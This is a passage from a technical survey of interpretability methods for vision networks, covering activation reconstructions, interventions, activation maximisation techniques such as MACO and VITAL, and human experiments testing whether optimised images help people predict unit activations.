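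Decoders can produce the same mismatch. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn the output vector of CLIP's image network back into images. They tried it on a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder still mostly produced apples and never produced an iPod.

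In this case the reconstructions show the apple, which had almost no effect on the label, but not the iPod, which determined it. Someone who looked only at the reconstructions would therefore predict the wrong label. The information behind the "iPod" label must still be in the vector, because CLIP computes its label from that vector.

To test whether a network uses colour, a researcher has to change the colour and watch the output. The simplest way is to recolour the photograph. If the label changes, the network uses colour somewhere, but this doesn't identify the layer or the activations involved. For that, the researcher has to intervene inside the network. Suppose u is a direction of length one along which a layer's activations appear to encode colour, a is the activation vector for a red car, and b is the vector for a blue one. The intervention replaces a with

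a′ = a + (u · b − u · a) u,

which gives the red car the blue car's value along u and leaves everything else alone. The rest of the network then runs on a′. If the output changes as it would for a blue car, the network uses what u encodes.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) applies this idea to vision transformers that compare two objects. It learns a set of directions for colour, then replaces one object's values along those directions with values from an object of another colour. If the two objects matched before, the network should now classify them as different. Because the directions are optimized to change the network's answer, the replacement might transfer the answer itself instead of the colour, and the method has to guard against this.

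A negative result is harder to interpret. The network may encode colour along other directions too, or a′ may be so unlike any real activation vector that the later layers respond strangely. Still, interventions test whether the network uses the information, which neither a probe nor a reconstruction can do alone.

### The coloured apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox combined recolouring with reconstruction. They took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue copies by changing its hue, and ran all three through AlexNet. The last layer outputs 1,000 activations, one per class, and the largest determines the predicted label. They then gave the decoder three versions of each activation vector:

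- **All 1,000 activations.** The reconstruction was blurred but had the right colour for each of the three apples.
- **Only the five largest, with the others set to zero.** The reconstruction was much poorer.
- **All except the five largest.** The reconstruction was about as good as with the full set.

Most of the information the decoder could use, including colour, was in the activations for classes to which the network gave very low probabilities. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect this to "dark knowledge", the finding that the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry more information than the answer it gives. A blue apple and a red apple may both get a label for some round object, but they should activate hundreds of unrelated classes to different degrees.

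The activations that decide the label were nearly useless for recovering the picture, which could be reconstructed almost entirely from the others. This illustrates well how the information that can be read from a network's activations differs from the information the network uses.

The comparison between five activations and 995 is lopsided, though, because keeping any five of the 1,000 would probably ruin the reconstruction. A fairer test would compare the five largest with five chosen at random. The decoder was also not trained on vectors with 995 zeros, which may explain some of the poor quality. The third version is more convincing because it removed very little and the decoder still recovered the picture.

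Dosovitskiy and Brox also concluded that colour can be very important for classification. Their evidence was the network's predictions for the three apples, which are forward measurements. The reconstructions showed that the last layer still encodes the colour, and roughly which activations encode it. Training one hue probe on the five largest activations and another on the rest could have measured the difference for thousands of objects instead of one apple.

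### Editing activations and decoding the result

Decoders can also show what happens when someone changes the activations directly. Dosovitskiy and Brox moved gradually from one photograph's activations to another's. For the last convolutional layer, the decoded images looked like the two photographs laid over each other. For the first fully connected layer, one image smoothly turned into the other. This suggests that the two layers are organised differently, but their decoders also had different architectures.

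Ramesh and colleagues sorted the directions in CLIP's output by how much they vary across images, then decoded images using only the first 20 directions, then 30, and so on up to 320. The early directions determined what kind of thing was in the scene, such as food and perhaps a container, and later ones added details, such as tomatoes and a bottle. The method didn't require anyone to decide in advance what a direction might mean.

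Allakhverdov and colleagues tested a more specific idea, that a simple change to an image's colours corresponds to a simple change to its activations. Their first experiment swapped red and blue, so a pixel (r, g, b) became (b, g, r):

1. They took 1,024 photographs and made a colour-swapped copy of each.
2. They ran both versions through SigLIP2 and paired the activation vectors patch by patch.
3. They found the matrix Q that best turned each original vector into its swapped partner. They required Q to preserve lengths and, because swapping twice restores the image, to undo itself when applied twice.
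4. They applied Q to the activations of new photographs and decoded the result.

The decoded images looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours had really been swapped.

The eigenvalues of Q provide another check. If Q has to undo itself and Qv = λv for some nonzero vector v, then applying Q twice gives λ²v = v, so λ is either +1 or −1. The swap leaves directions with +1 unchanged and reverses those with −1, like the difference r − b in a pixel. Because the requirement that Q undo itself guarantees these values, finding them is not evidence about SigLIP2. More informatively, the values still clustered near +1 and −1 when Allakhverdov and colleagues removed both requirements.

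They conclude that rotations of the activation vectors, "rather than spatial transformations", control colour. But they applied the same matrix to each patch separately from the start and did not compare it with a map that mixes patches.

In the second experiment, they weakened the blue channel with a coefficient of 0.9 and fitted an unrestricted matrix in the same way. Repeating this change many times would remove blue and leave red and green unchanged. The matrix should therefore have some values λ equal to 1 and the rest smaller than 1 in magnitude, and it did. After twelve applications, the decoded pictures looked nearly identical to photographs with no blue. This match is slightly closer than expected, because if each application multiplies blue by 0.9, twelve should leave 28% of it.

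Steps 1 to 3 use only forward passes. The matrix knows nothing about the decoder, and the most direct test of it doesn't need one either. For new photographs x with colour-swapped copies x*, one could calculate

‖Q f(x) − f(x*)‖² / ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖²,

which is 0 if Q predicts the new activations perfectly and 1 if it does no better than leaving them unchanged. Allakhverdov and colleagues report the values of λ and the decoded pictures, but not an error of this kind.

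The pictures added detail that the error figure lacked. An error of 0.1 doesn't show what is wrong with the remaining tenth, but a viewer would notice if swapping the colours also removed a person from the scene. However, decoded pictures are a lenient test. Onoo and colleagues could recover photographs even after adding a lot of noise to the activations, including in the early and middle layers of DINOv2 and the early layers of CLIP, both of which are transformers like SigLIP2. An edited vector can therefore give the expected picture while being far from anything the network would produce, and another system that reads those activations might be more sensitive to the difference.

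### Where the colours in colourisation come from

The third experiment turned grey photographs into colour ones. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix that maps the activations of a grey photograph to those of the colour original, applied it to the activations of new grey photographs and decoded the results into images. The method worked well for skin, trees, grass, sky and animals with a uniform colour. They argue that SigLIP2 must have learned which colours are plausible for which objects, because no fixed rule for individual pixels can turn grey grass green.

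The decoder could have supplied these colours itself. Suppose the matrix only adds the same component to every patch, one that means "this is a colour photograph". The decoder would then receive a patch that looks like grass and is marked as coming from a colour photograph. Because it was trained mostly on ordinary photographs, it would make the patch green, as the decoders for colourless descriptions do.

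As a precaution, Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the decoder without exposing it to the edits, and on different photographs from those used to fit the matrices. This prevents the decoder from learning to make a particular edit look right, but its reconstructions can still reflect what it learned about grass in training.

The same concern hardly affects the colour swap, because a decoder that relied on typical colours would resist painting people blue.

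A third possibility is that the matrix learned the colours. It has 768 × 768 weights, enough to learn that patches with grass-like activations should be green. A linear map could do this only if grass is easy to pick out from SigLIP2's activations, so the result would still be informative about SigLIP2. But the association between grass and green would have come from the photographs used to fit the matrix.

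A forward measurement could help separate these explanations. One could train a colour probe on real colour photographs of objects whose colour varies, such as cars, so that it detects colour rather than inferring it from the object, and then apply it to the edited activations. If the probe found no green in the edited grass patches, the decoder must have added it. One could also train a second decoder only on photographs with red and blue swapped, in which skies are orange. This decoder should still produce a blue sky if the edited activations encode a blue sky, but an orange one if they encode only "sky, in colour".

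### Pictures that led to a forward test

The best case for reconstructions is that they suggest things to measure, as DETR's stop sign did when it turned from green to red.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found a stranger example. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged the vectors on a map with similar ones close together and divided the map into cells. They then averaged the vectors in each cell, generated an image from each average and used gradients to estimate which classes the average supported.

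When researchers compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark images looked like the red stitching on a baseball. Perhaps the network was using the same feature for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. So they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

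Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each of several such confusions on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five cases. They also compared these patches with patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come simply from covering up the original object.

The forward tests confirm that the confusion is real, but finding it may not have required the images. The gradient estimates, which are forward measurements plus a backward pass, had already linked that cell to "baseball". In other examples, the same estimates linked a feature for scuba divers' air tanks to "steam locomotive" and one for noodles in a wok to "carbonara". A list of surprising class names might have led to the same patches. The images made the connection easier to notice and suggested a reason for it, and they would matter more for a feature that matched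 none of the network's classes. Carter and colleagues say another approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically.

Vondrick and colleagues used inversion to explain a detector's false alarms. They inverted the HOG features of image regions wrongly labelled as cars, chairs or people, and the results looked like cars, chairs and people. They concluded that the features caused the errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more data probably wouldn't help. To test this, they asked people to do the same task using only inverted features. Participants did about as well as the detector at finding cars, slightly better at finding chairs and slightly worse at finding people. With the original image regions, they were almost perfect at finding chairs.

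This test depends on the inversions, however, so some of the detail missing from the pictures may still have been in the features. Vondrick and colleagues found that a much slower method, which took days per image, recovered more fine detail than the one they used. Training a stronger classifier directly on the features would have been a better test of what they allow a classifier to do.

Forward checks can also contradict a reconstructed image. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used this to search for images whose vectors matched that of a written prompt. For some innocent prompts, the search produced images that an automatic filter flagged as sexually explicit, including 94 out of 100 for one actress's name.

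Kazemi and colleagues then compared the prompts with a list of 11,913 words. Several of the words closest to the actress's name were sexual, so CLIP's text vectors contain the association that the images suggested. The prompt "a beautiful landscape" also produced flagged images from three random starts, but its 20 closest words were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". The obscene words were close only to the generated image, so the search had found an image that matched both the prompt and words unrelated to landscapes.

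## Generating images that strongly activate a unit

Carter and colleagues made the images in their atlas by searching for images that produced a chosen response inside the network. Activation maximisation is the simplest such search because it targets a single unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers study a brain cell by looking for the stimuli that make it fire most.

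Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed the method as an alternative to top-activating real images. With real images, it is unclear how many to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each one activated the unit. So they searched all possible images for

x* = the image that maximises fᵢ(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and ρ is the average length of the images in the dataset. The search has five steps:

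1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would alter fᵢ(x).
3. Move the image a little way along the gradient, x ← x + η ∂fᵢ/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Without step 4, the search could simply increase the contrast. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w · x, so doubling every pixel value doubles the sum. Among images of length ρ, the sum is largest for ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own filter rescaled. A unit in layer three has no single filter to display, and the search is meant to supply a substitute.

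Erhan and colleagues tried this on small three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Each pattern mainly activated the unit it was made for.

Tjoa and Guan doubted that such solutions would be unique, and in larger networks they aren't. For one unit, *Feature Visualization* generated an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) also searched for a batch of very different images that all activate a unit strongly, to find out which changes don't affect the unit's response.

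### Why the plain search returns noise

On a large convolutional network, the five steps usually produce fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and near the current image the unit behaves like a weighted sum with weights of average size 0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by about 15, but nobody would notice the change. Adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an image alter the label the network gives it, work the same way.

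The way filters move across an image also adds a pattern. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels fall under four positions of the filter, some under two and some under only one. Even if all the weights are equal, the gradient is four times as large at some pixels as at their diagonal neighbours, so each update adds a faint checkerboard to the image. *Feature Visualization* identifies moving filters more than one pixel at a time, along with pooling, as an important source of the noise, but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

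The noisy image strongly activates the unit, which is what the search optimizes for. But photographs rarely contain such patterns, so people can learn little from the image about how the unit responds to photographs.

### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedies discourage fine detail, either by adding the total-variation penalty from Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions to the search or by blurring the image after each step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints to get clearer pictures. Penalties on fine detail also suppress sharp edges, even if the unit responds to them.

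**Random shifts** remove patterns that only work when every pixel is in exactly the right place. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* moved the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that the unit's response survives small movements, which isn't always true. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early-layer feature that responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner lines up with the patch grid. Random shifts would disrupt that alignment.

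**Optimising in Fourier space** means adjusting the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image, instead of its pixels. If the strength of a wave in the image is x = wz and the search adjusts z, a step along the gradient moves x by w² times as much as it would if the search adjusted x directly. With w = 10 for a coarse wave and w = 1 for a fine one, the same gradient moves the coarse wave 100 times as far. The image with the highest activation is still the same, but the search is more likely to reach a smooth one first. *Feature Visualization* does not establish whether this only speeds up the search or changes where it ends, because its searches were still improving when they stopped.

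Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this method fails on newer networks. Its images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do, a problem they did not see with the older VGG. Their alternative, MACO, uses the two numbers that describe each wave: its magnitude, or how strong it is, and its phase, or where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases φ:

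x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. It needs only two random changes at each step, a crop and some added noise.

MACO therefore gives every image the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit responds to wire mesh or clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to differ from the natural mixture, for instance to show a feature that the network shouldn't be using.

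On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO's images got an average class score of about 5.1. Leaving out the crops raised the score to 8.2, and leaving out the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images looked less like real photographs by both of the MACO paper's measures. A legible optimised image therefore often activates the unit much less than the strongest possible image would.

**Learned generators** impose the strongest assumption. A generator G is a network trained to turn a short code z into a realistic image, and the search looks for the code that maximises fᵢ(G(z)). The results can look almost like photographs. But if a unit responds to something G can't produce, the search will never find it, and G may add details that don't affect the unit. Fel and colleagues reject generators because nobody can separate the two networks' contributions, a problem decoders share.

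### Matching the activations of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximising the activation altogether. Their method makes an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, take 50 random photographs of it. For a unit inside the network, take the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
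2. Run them through the network and record the activations of every channel at several layers.
3. For each channel, sort each reference image's activations from lowest to highest, then average the sorted lists.
4. Run the generated image through the network and rank its activations in the same channel. The target for each one is the value with the same rank in the averaged list.
5. Adjust the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference from the targets, with small penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

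Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference images give the sorted lists (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 3, 7). Their average is (0, 0, 2, 6), so real images typically have one strong response. A generated image that repeats the same motif everywhere might give (4, 5, 3, 6). Matching these values to the average by rank gives the targets (0, 2, 0, 6), and the mean squared difference is 8.5. Ordinary activation maximisation would favour the repetition because repetition raises the channel's total, whereas matching pushes three of the four values down.

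But the ranking ignores position. Any arrangement of 0, 0, 2 and 6 would match perfectly, so the right parts can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report distorted structure in their images of a Persian cat and a husky, and unclear images of complex objects such as ambulances.

Matching can also copy things that appear alongside what the unit detects. If birds often stand on grass, the reference patches for a beak detector will activate grass channels too. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from the unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to it. Grass has little relevance to a beak detector, so it mostly disappears from the image. When Görgün and colleagues tried the same weighting on the class "agaric",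 a kind of mushroom, only the cap remained. They describe this as a trade-off because the result may be closer to the network's reasoning but harder for a person to recognise.

They tested the class images on ResNet50 itself and on CLIP, which had to pick the right name from ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Images made for ResNet50's classes | ResNet50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
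|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion, which raises the class score and matches activation statistics | 100% | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% |

VITAL's images are clearly much easier to recognise. The size of its lead over MACO is less certain, because MACO's results depend heavily on its settings. With 1,024-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, ResNet50 recognised only 2.10% of them. Fel and colleagues had found that six other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images they made for a related network. (Both methods also beat older ones in tests with people, which the next section covers.)

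A more basic problem is that the class version of VITAL never uses the class unit. It matches activations in earlier layers to those of human-labelled photographs, so replacing ResNet50's final weights with random numbers would not change the image. In effect, it inverts the typical activations of a class. A high CLIP score shows that those activations can produce a recognisable picture, but not what raises the class score. The images also depend heavily on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.30%, while ResNet50 still gave the intended label 99.93% of the time.

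For units inside the network, the target does affect the result, through the choice of patches and the relevance scores. Görgün and colleagues compared images generated for 90 such units with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. A randomly chosen VITAL image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen image from those 50 about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO, even though both of those methods try to maximise activation. But VITAL needs top-activating real images to start from, so it can't reveal a unit's response to something missing from the dataset.

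VITAL's results also cast doubt on what people infer from blurry images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used the Fourier method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, which they attribute to its use of attention. But on a larger vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.17% of VITAL's class images and only 1.67% of the Fourier method's, so the diffuseness may come from the search method.

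### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond to more than one kind of thing. *Feature Visualization* describes one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues found a channel that responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to mattresses and racing cars.

If a unit's activation is 0.6 times the amount of "cat" in an image plus 0.8 times the amount of "car", then the best image of length 1 mixes 0.6 of cat with 0.8 of car. It gives an activation of 1, compared with 0.8 for a pure car and 0.6 for a pure cat. A search for the image that most activates the unit therefore returns a hybrid that looks like neither. In a deep network, the search might also find only the car. VITAL can cluster the patches that most activate a unit and make one image per cluster. For a unit that responds to both burritos and dogs, this produces a separate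 image of each.

Many researchers now choose a different target. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activation vector a from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b)), â = W_dec z + b.

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make â as close to a as possible. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one *feature*. Ideally, cats and cars get separate features, even though a single neuron responds to both. The search can then maximise zᵢ instead of a neuron's activation. *SALVE* (2025) does this with random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

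There is some evidence that these features are better targets. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers and 16 non-experts rated features and raw neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features more interpretable in every layer. But the ratings were based on real images, so the result doesn't show that optimised images of the features are clear.

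Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They used a language model to name each feature's concept from captions of image patches, then to predict the feature's activations on other images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well. This score also didn't agree with another measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. Captions lose visual detail, which may explain some of the low scores. Still, a feature can help reconstruct a layer's activations accurately without representing anything a person would name.

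### Features inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. It is a *latent diffusion model*, a diffusion model that works on a compressed code and then decodes the code into a picture. A unit can have different roles early and late in the removal of noise, so one image may not describe it. Their method works as follows:

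1. Find up to three time-steps at which the unit is most often among the 20 most active.
2. Generate a starting picture while adding the unit's direction to the layer's activations, and compress it into a code z.
3. Optionally mix in the amount of noise the model expects at the chosen time-step, using √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ is set by the time-step.
4. Adjust z for 100 steps to raise the unit's activation. Penalise values outside the range from −3 to 3, which the decoder has rarely encountered.
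5. Decode z into a picture.

The starting picture was essential. Without it, every unit they tested gave noise.

One study compared raw channels with sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. Images generated for raw channel 25 showed a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Raw channel 1214 gave butterfly-like shapes at one time-step and noise at the others. Feature 10331 gave human figures, consistent with its top-activating images, at two of its three time-steps.

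The optimised images for feature 9984 were coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images had no object or texture in common, but they shared a diagonal composition that was easy to miss before seeing the strokes. The starting pictures had no diagonal structure, so they don't explain the result. Mirroring the real images would be a simple forward test. If the feature detects this diagonal, its activation should fall.

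The comparison with raw channels is weaker evidence. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by eye and used different ones for channels and features. They describe the channels' images as adversarial, noting that channel 25 reached 14.3 when its normal range is 3 to 5. But feature 9984 reached 10.6 when its normal maximum is 3 to 4, so its image is nearly as extreme. The study covers one layer of one model and includes no blind ratings of the images.

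### Signals along the way and groups of units

Tjoa and Guan also asked whether the intermediate signals in activation maximisation help identify the role of a group of neurons. The most obvious such signals are the gradients at each step. MACO and VITAL average these gradients over the whole search and use the result to make unimportant parts of the image transparent. The average shows where the search concentrated its changes, but not what any group of neurons does.

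Görgün and colleagues learned more by choosing which layers to match. When they used only ResNet50's early layers, the image reproduced mainly colours and textures. Deeper layers added the shape and structure of objects, along with more noise. In this case the signals do give some information about a group of units, if the group is a whole layer.

For smaller groups, they built "small circuits". They picked the three channels in the last hidden layer most relevant to a class, made an image for each and labelled its likely meaning. The zebra channels appeared to respond to stripes and coat texture. For a dog breed, the channels seemed to detect legs, ears and fur of a particular colour.

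The relevance scores, computed from real images, determined which channels belonged together. The optimised images only helped people to name them, and the names are untested guesses. Optimised images for one "pineapple" channel showed groups of fruit, which Görgün and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting because many training photographs show pineapples in groups. Setting that channel to zero and testing ResNet50 on photographs of single pineapples and of groups would show whether the channel matters more for the groups.

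## Human tests of generated and real example images

One way to test Görgün and colleagues' guesses about their channels is to show people the optimised images and ask them to predict which new photographs will activate each channel. Borowski and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2020. For comparison, they showed participants the real images that produced the strongest activations, a baseline they expected the optimised images to beat easily.

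### Choosing between two photographs

The experiment used channels from Inception V1 and optimised images made with the Fourier method. Each trial had four steps:

1. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a channel, and the other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. All 18 are optimised images or all 18 are real.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the channel's range of activations on ImageNet and the other from the bottom.
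3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and says how confident they are on a three-point scale.
4. The screen shows the correct answer.

Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct with optimised images | Correct with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
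| Second laboratory experiment, same layout | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one strongly activating image and no others | 23 | 65% | 73% |
| Crowdsourced repeat, 2021 | 260 | 65% | 84% |

Participants in the first experiment also did some trials without reference images, and scored close to 50% on these. The optimised images therefore helped, but the real ones helped more. Participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real images and were more often very confident when they were right.

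Expertise made no significant difference. The second experiment compared lay people with people who knew convolutional networks or had worked with optimised images, and both groups did better with real images. Borowski and colleagues included some channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially interpretable, and participants did better with real images on those too, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain the result. A few participants described the optimised images as exhausting to understand.

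The crowdsourced repeat appears in an appendix to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by largely the same team. It showed optimised images to 130 people and real ones to another 130, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference half as large as the original. The difference was larger than the original, at 19 percentage points.

A participant can answer correctly without understanding the channel. If the images that activate a channel least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the participant can simply choose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would score 50%, but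 participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

A score of 65% with optimised images may therefore reflect less understanding than it seems to. One can't simply subtract the 10 points, because Colin and colleagues used real images and other networks. Elimination may also explain part of the advantage of real images, since a photograph that barely activates a channel probably looks more like other such photographs than like an optimised image. But it can't explain the whole advantage, because real images still led by eight points in the single-image condition, which had no weakly activating references to eliminate with.

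### Larger networks and harder questions

Researchers had mostly tuned their methods for optimising images on Inception V1, so it should have been a favourable case for those images, even though it is an old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 1,900 crowdworkers, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. To avoid favouring one network, they set the search length and image diversity separately for each, so that the optimised images activated their units to a comparable degree.

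Real images were more helpful than optimised ones for every network on which the researchers tested both. They made no optimised images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method and thought one step of an existing method was hard to justify. Adversarial training helped, as it does with feature inversion. Optimised images from a robust ResNet-50 led to significantly better predictions than those from an ordinary one, though real images still led to far better predictions than either.

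Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand. With real images, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on Inception V1. With optimised images, people's scores tended to fall as the networks became more accurate classifiers.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions about two networks harder. The original task used photographs from the very ends of each unit's activation range. The new version used a strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation and a less extreme weakly activating one. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with optimised ones.

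A common objection to the original experiment is that extreme real images may have an unfair advantage as references when the test photographs are also extreme real images. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, and that supporters of optimised images had presented these images' freedom from the limits of real photographs as a strength. The harder version also counts against the objection, because optimised images did not catch up when the test photographs were less extreme.

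The objection still partly holds, because the reference and test images were all photographs. Suppose a unit responds to fur and its top-activating real images all show dogs. A participant who concludes that the unit detects dogs will still correctly choose a dog over a truck. An optimised image showing only fur would explain the unit better but would not raise the participant's score.

### Hiding part of a photograph

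*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* removed this shortcut by using two copies of the same photograph. A plain square with sides 40% as long as the image's covers part of each copy. Its position minimizes the channel's activation in one copy and maximizes it in the other. Participants see nine reference images that strongly activate the channel, then try to choose the copy that activates it more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to fur should choose the copy where the fur is visible.

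The experiment covered 18 channels of Inception V1 and involved 323 crowdworkers. The analysis used 50 people in each of five groups, all of whom had passed checks on their attention. The groups saw different references:

- nine optimised images
- nine top-activating real images
- five real images and four optimised ones
- nine real images, blurred except for the patch that activated the channel most
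- no references

People shown optimised images answered correctly about 67% of the time. The three groups given other references scored between 66% and 67%, and the group given no references scored 60%. Only this last group differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test under every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so careless participants are not the main reason for the low scores.

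Even the small gain over having no references may overstate how much people learned. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. People with references scored only about four points higher than these simple rules.

The real images' large lead disappeared when both options came from the same photograph, which suggests that some of it came from general resemblance between photographs, as in the example of the dog and the truck. But the optimised images didn't do better than the real ones, although this task was designed to test the advantage their supporters claim for them.

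I would not conclude that the two kinds of image are equally good at showing what causes a unit to respond. The researchers wanted to make the signal as clear as possible, yet even they did only slightly better than people who followed a simple rule. When a task is this difficult, one kind of reference has little room to beat another, and the margins of error were three to five points. Results also varied greatly by channel: the answer was fairly easy to see for one whose references shared yellow and black colours, but people scored close to chance on many others.

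### Tests of newer optimised images

All the optimised images in these experiments came from the Fourier method or close variants of it. Researchers have since tested images from newer methods with people, but mainly in comparison with older optimised images.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which fixes the mixture of coarse and fine detail in an image, on a version of the occlusion task. They analysed answers from 174 of the 191 people they recruited, excluding those who scored significantly below chance. The units were class outputs such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot" in three networks. One group saw images from the Fourier method, two saw MACO images (one with unimportant areas made transparent), one saw no references, and none saw real images.

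A pilot with 42 people shows how much the placement of the squares matters. Fel and colleagues first put one square where it left the activation highest, as in the 2021 study. It often landed on the background, and people without references were right in 83% of trials. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without transparency and about 2 with it. Doubling the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 75%, for example. Images from the Fourier method made no significant difference.

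The gain from MACO is substantial, but it is hard to say what participants learned because the test used class units. Once they recognise broccoli in the reference, they only have to choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible. A photograph of broccoli, or just the word, might have helped as much. The test measures whether an image identifies its class, and it gives little evidence about units inside the network that have no name.

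Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which generates an image whose activations resemble those of real reference images. The main study had 58 participants and three parts. In one, people read a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image matched it. In another, they saw real patches that strongly activate a unit inside the network and rated how well the VITAL and MACO images matched them. In the third, they described a class image in their own words, and a language model measured how similar the description was to the class name.

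VITAL did best in all three parts. The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because nobody had told the participants what the image was supposed to show. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

In the part about inner units, real images appeared only as the standard that the optimised images had to match. VITAL has a built-in advantage there because it imitates patches of real images. A high rating shows that the imitation worked, but not that someone who sees the VITAL image understands the unit better than someone who sees the patches.

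People's confidence can also be a poor guide to how well they understand a feature. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features from six vision transformers and rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features. In a separate task, people had to click on the part of a new image that activated a feature, and they did worst on DINOv2.

The second VITAL study measured correct choices. Its 42 participants did the occlusion task for four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50:

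| References | Correct for class units | Correct for inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
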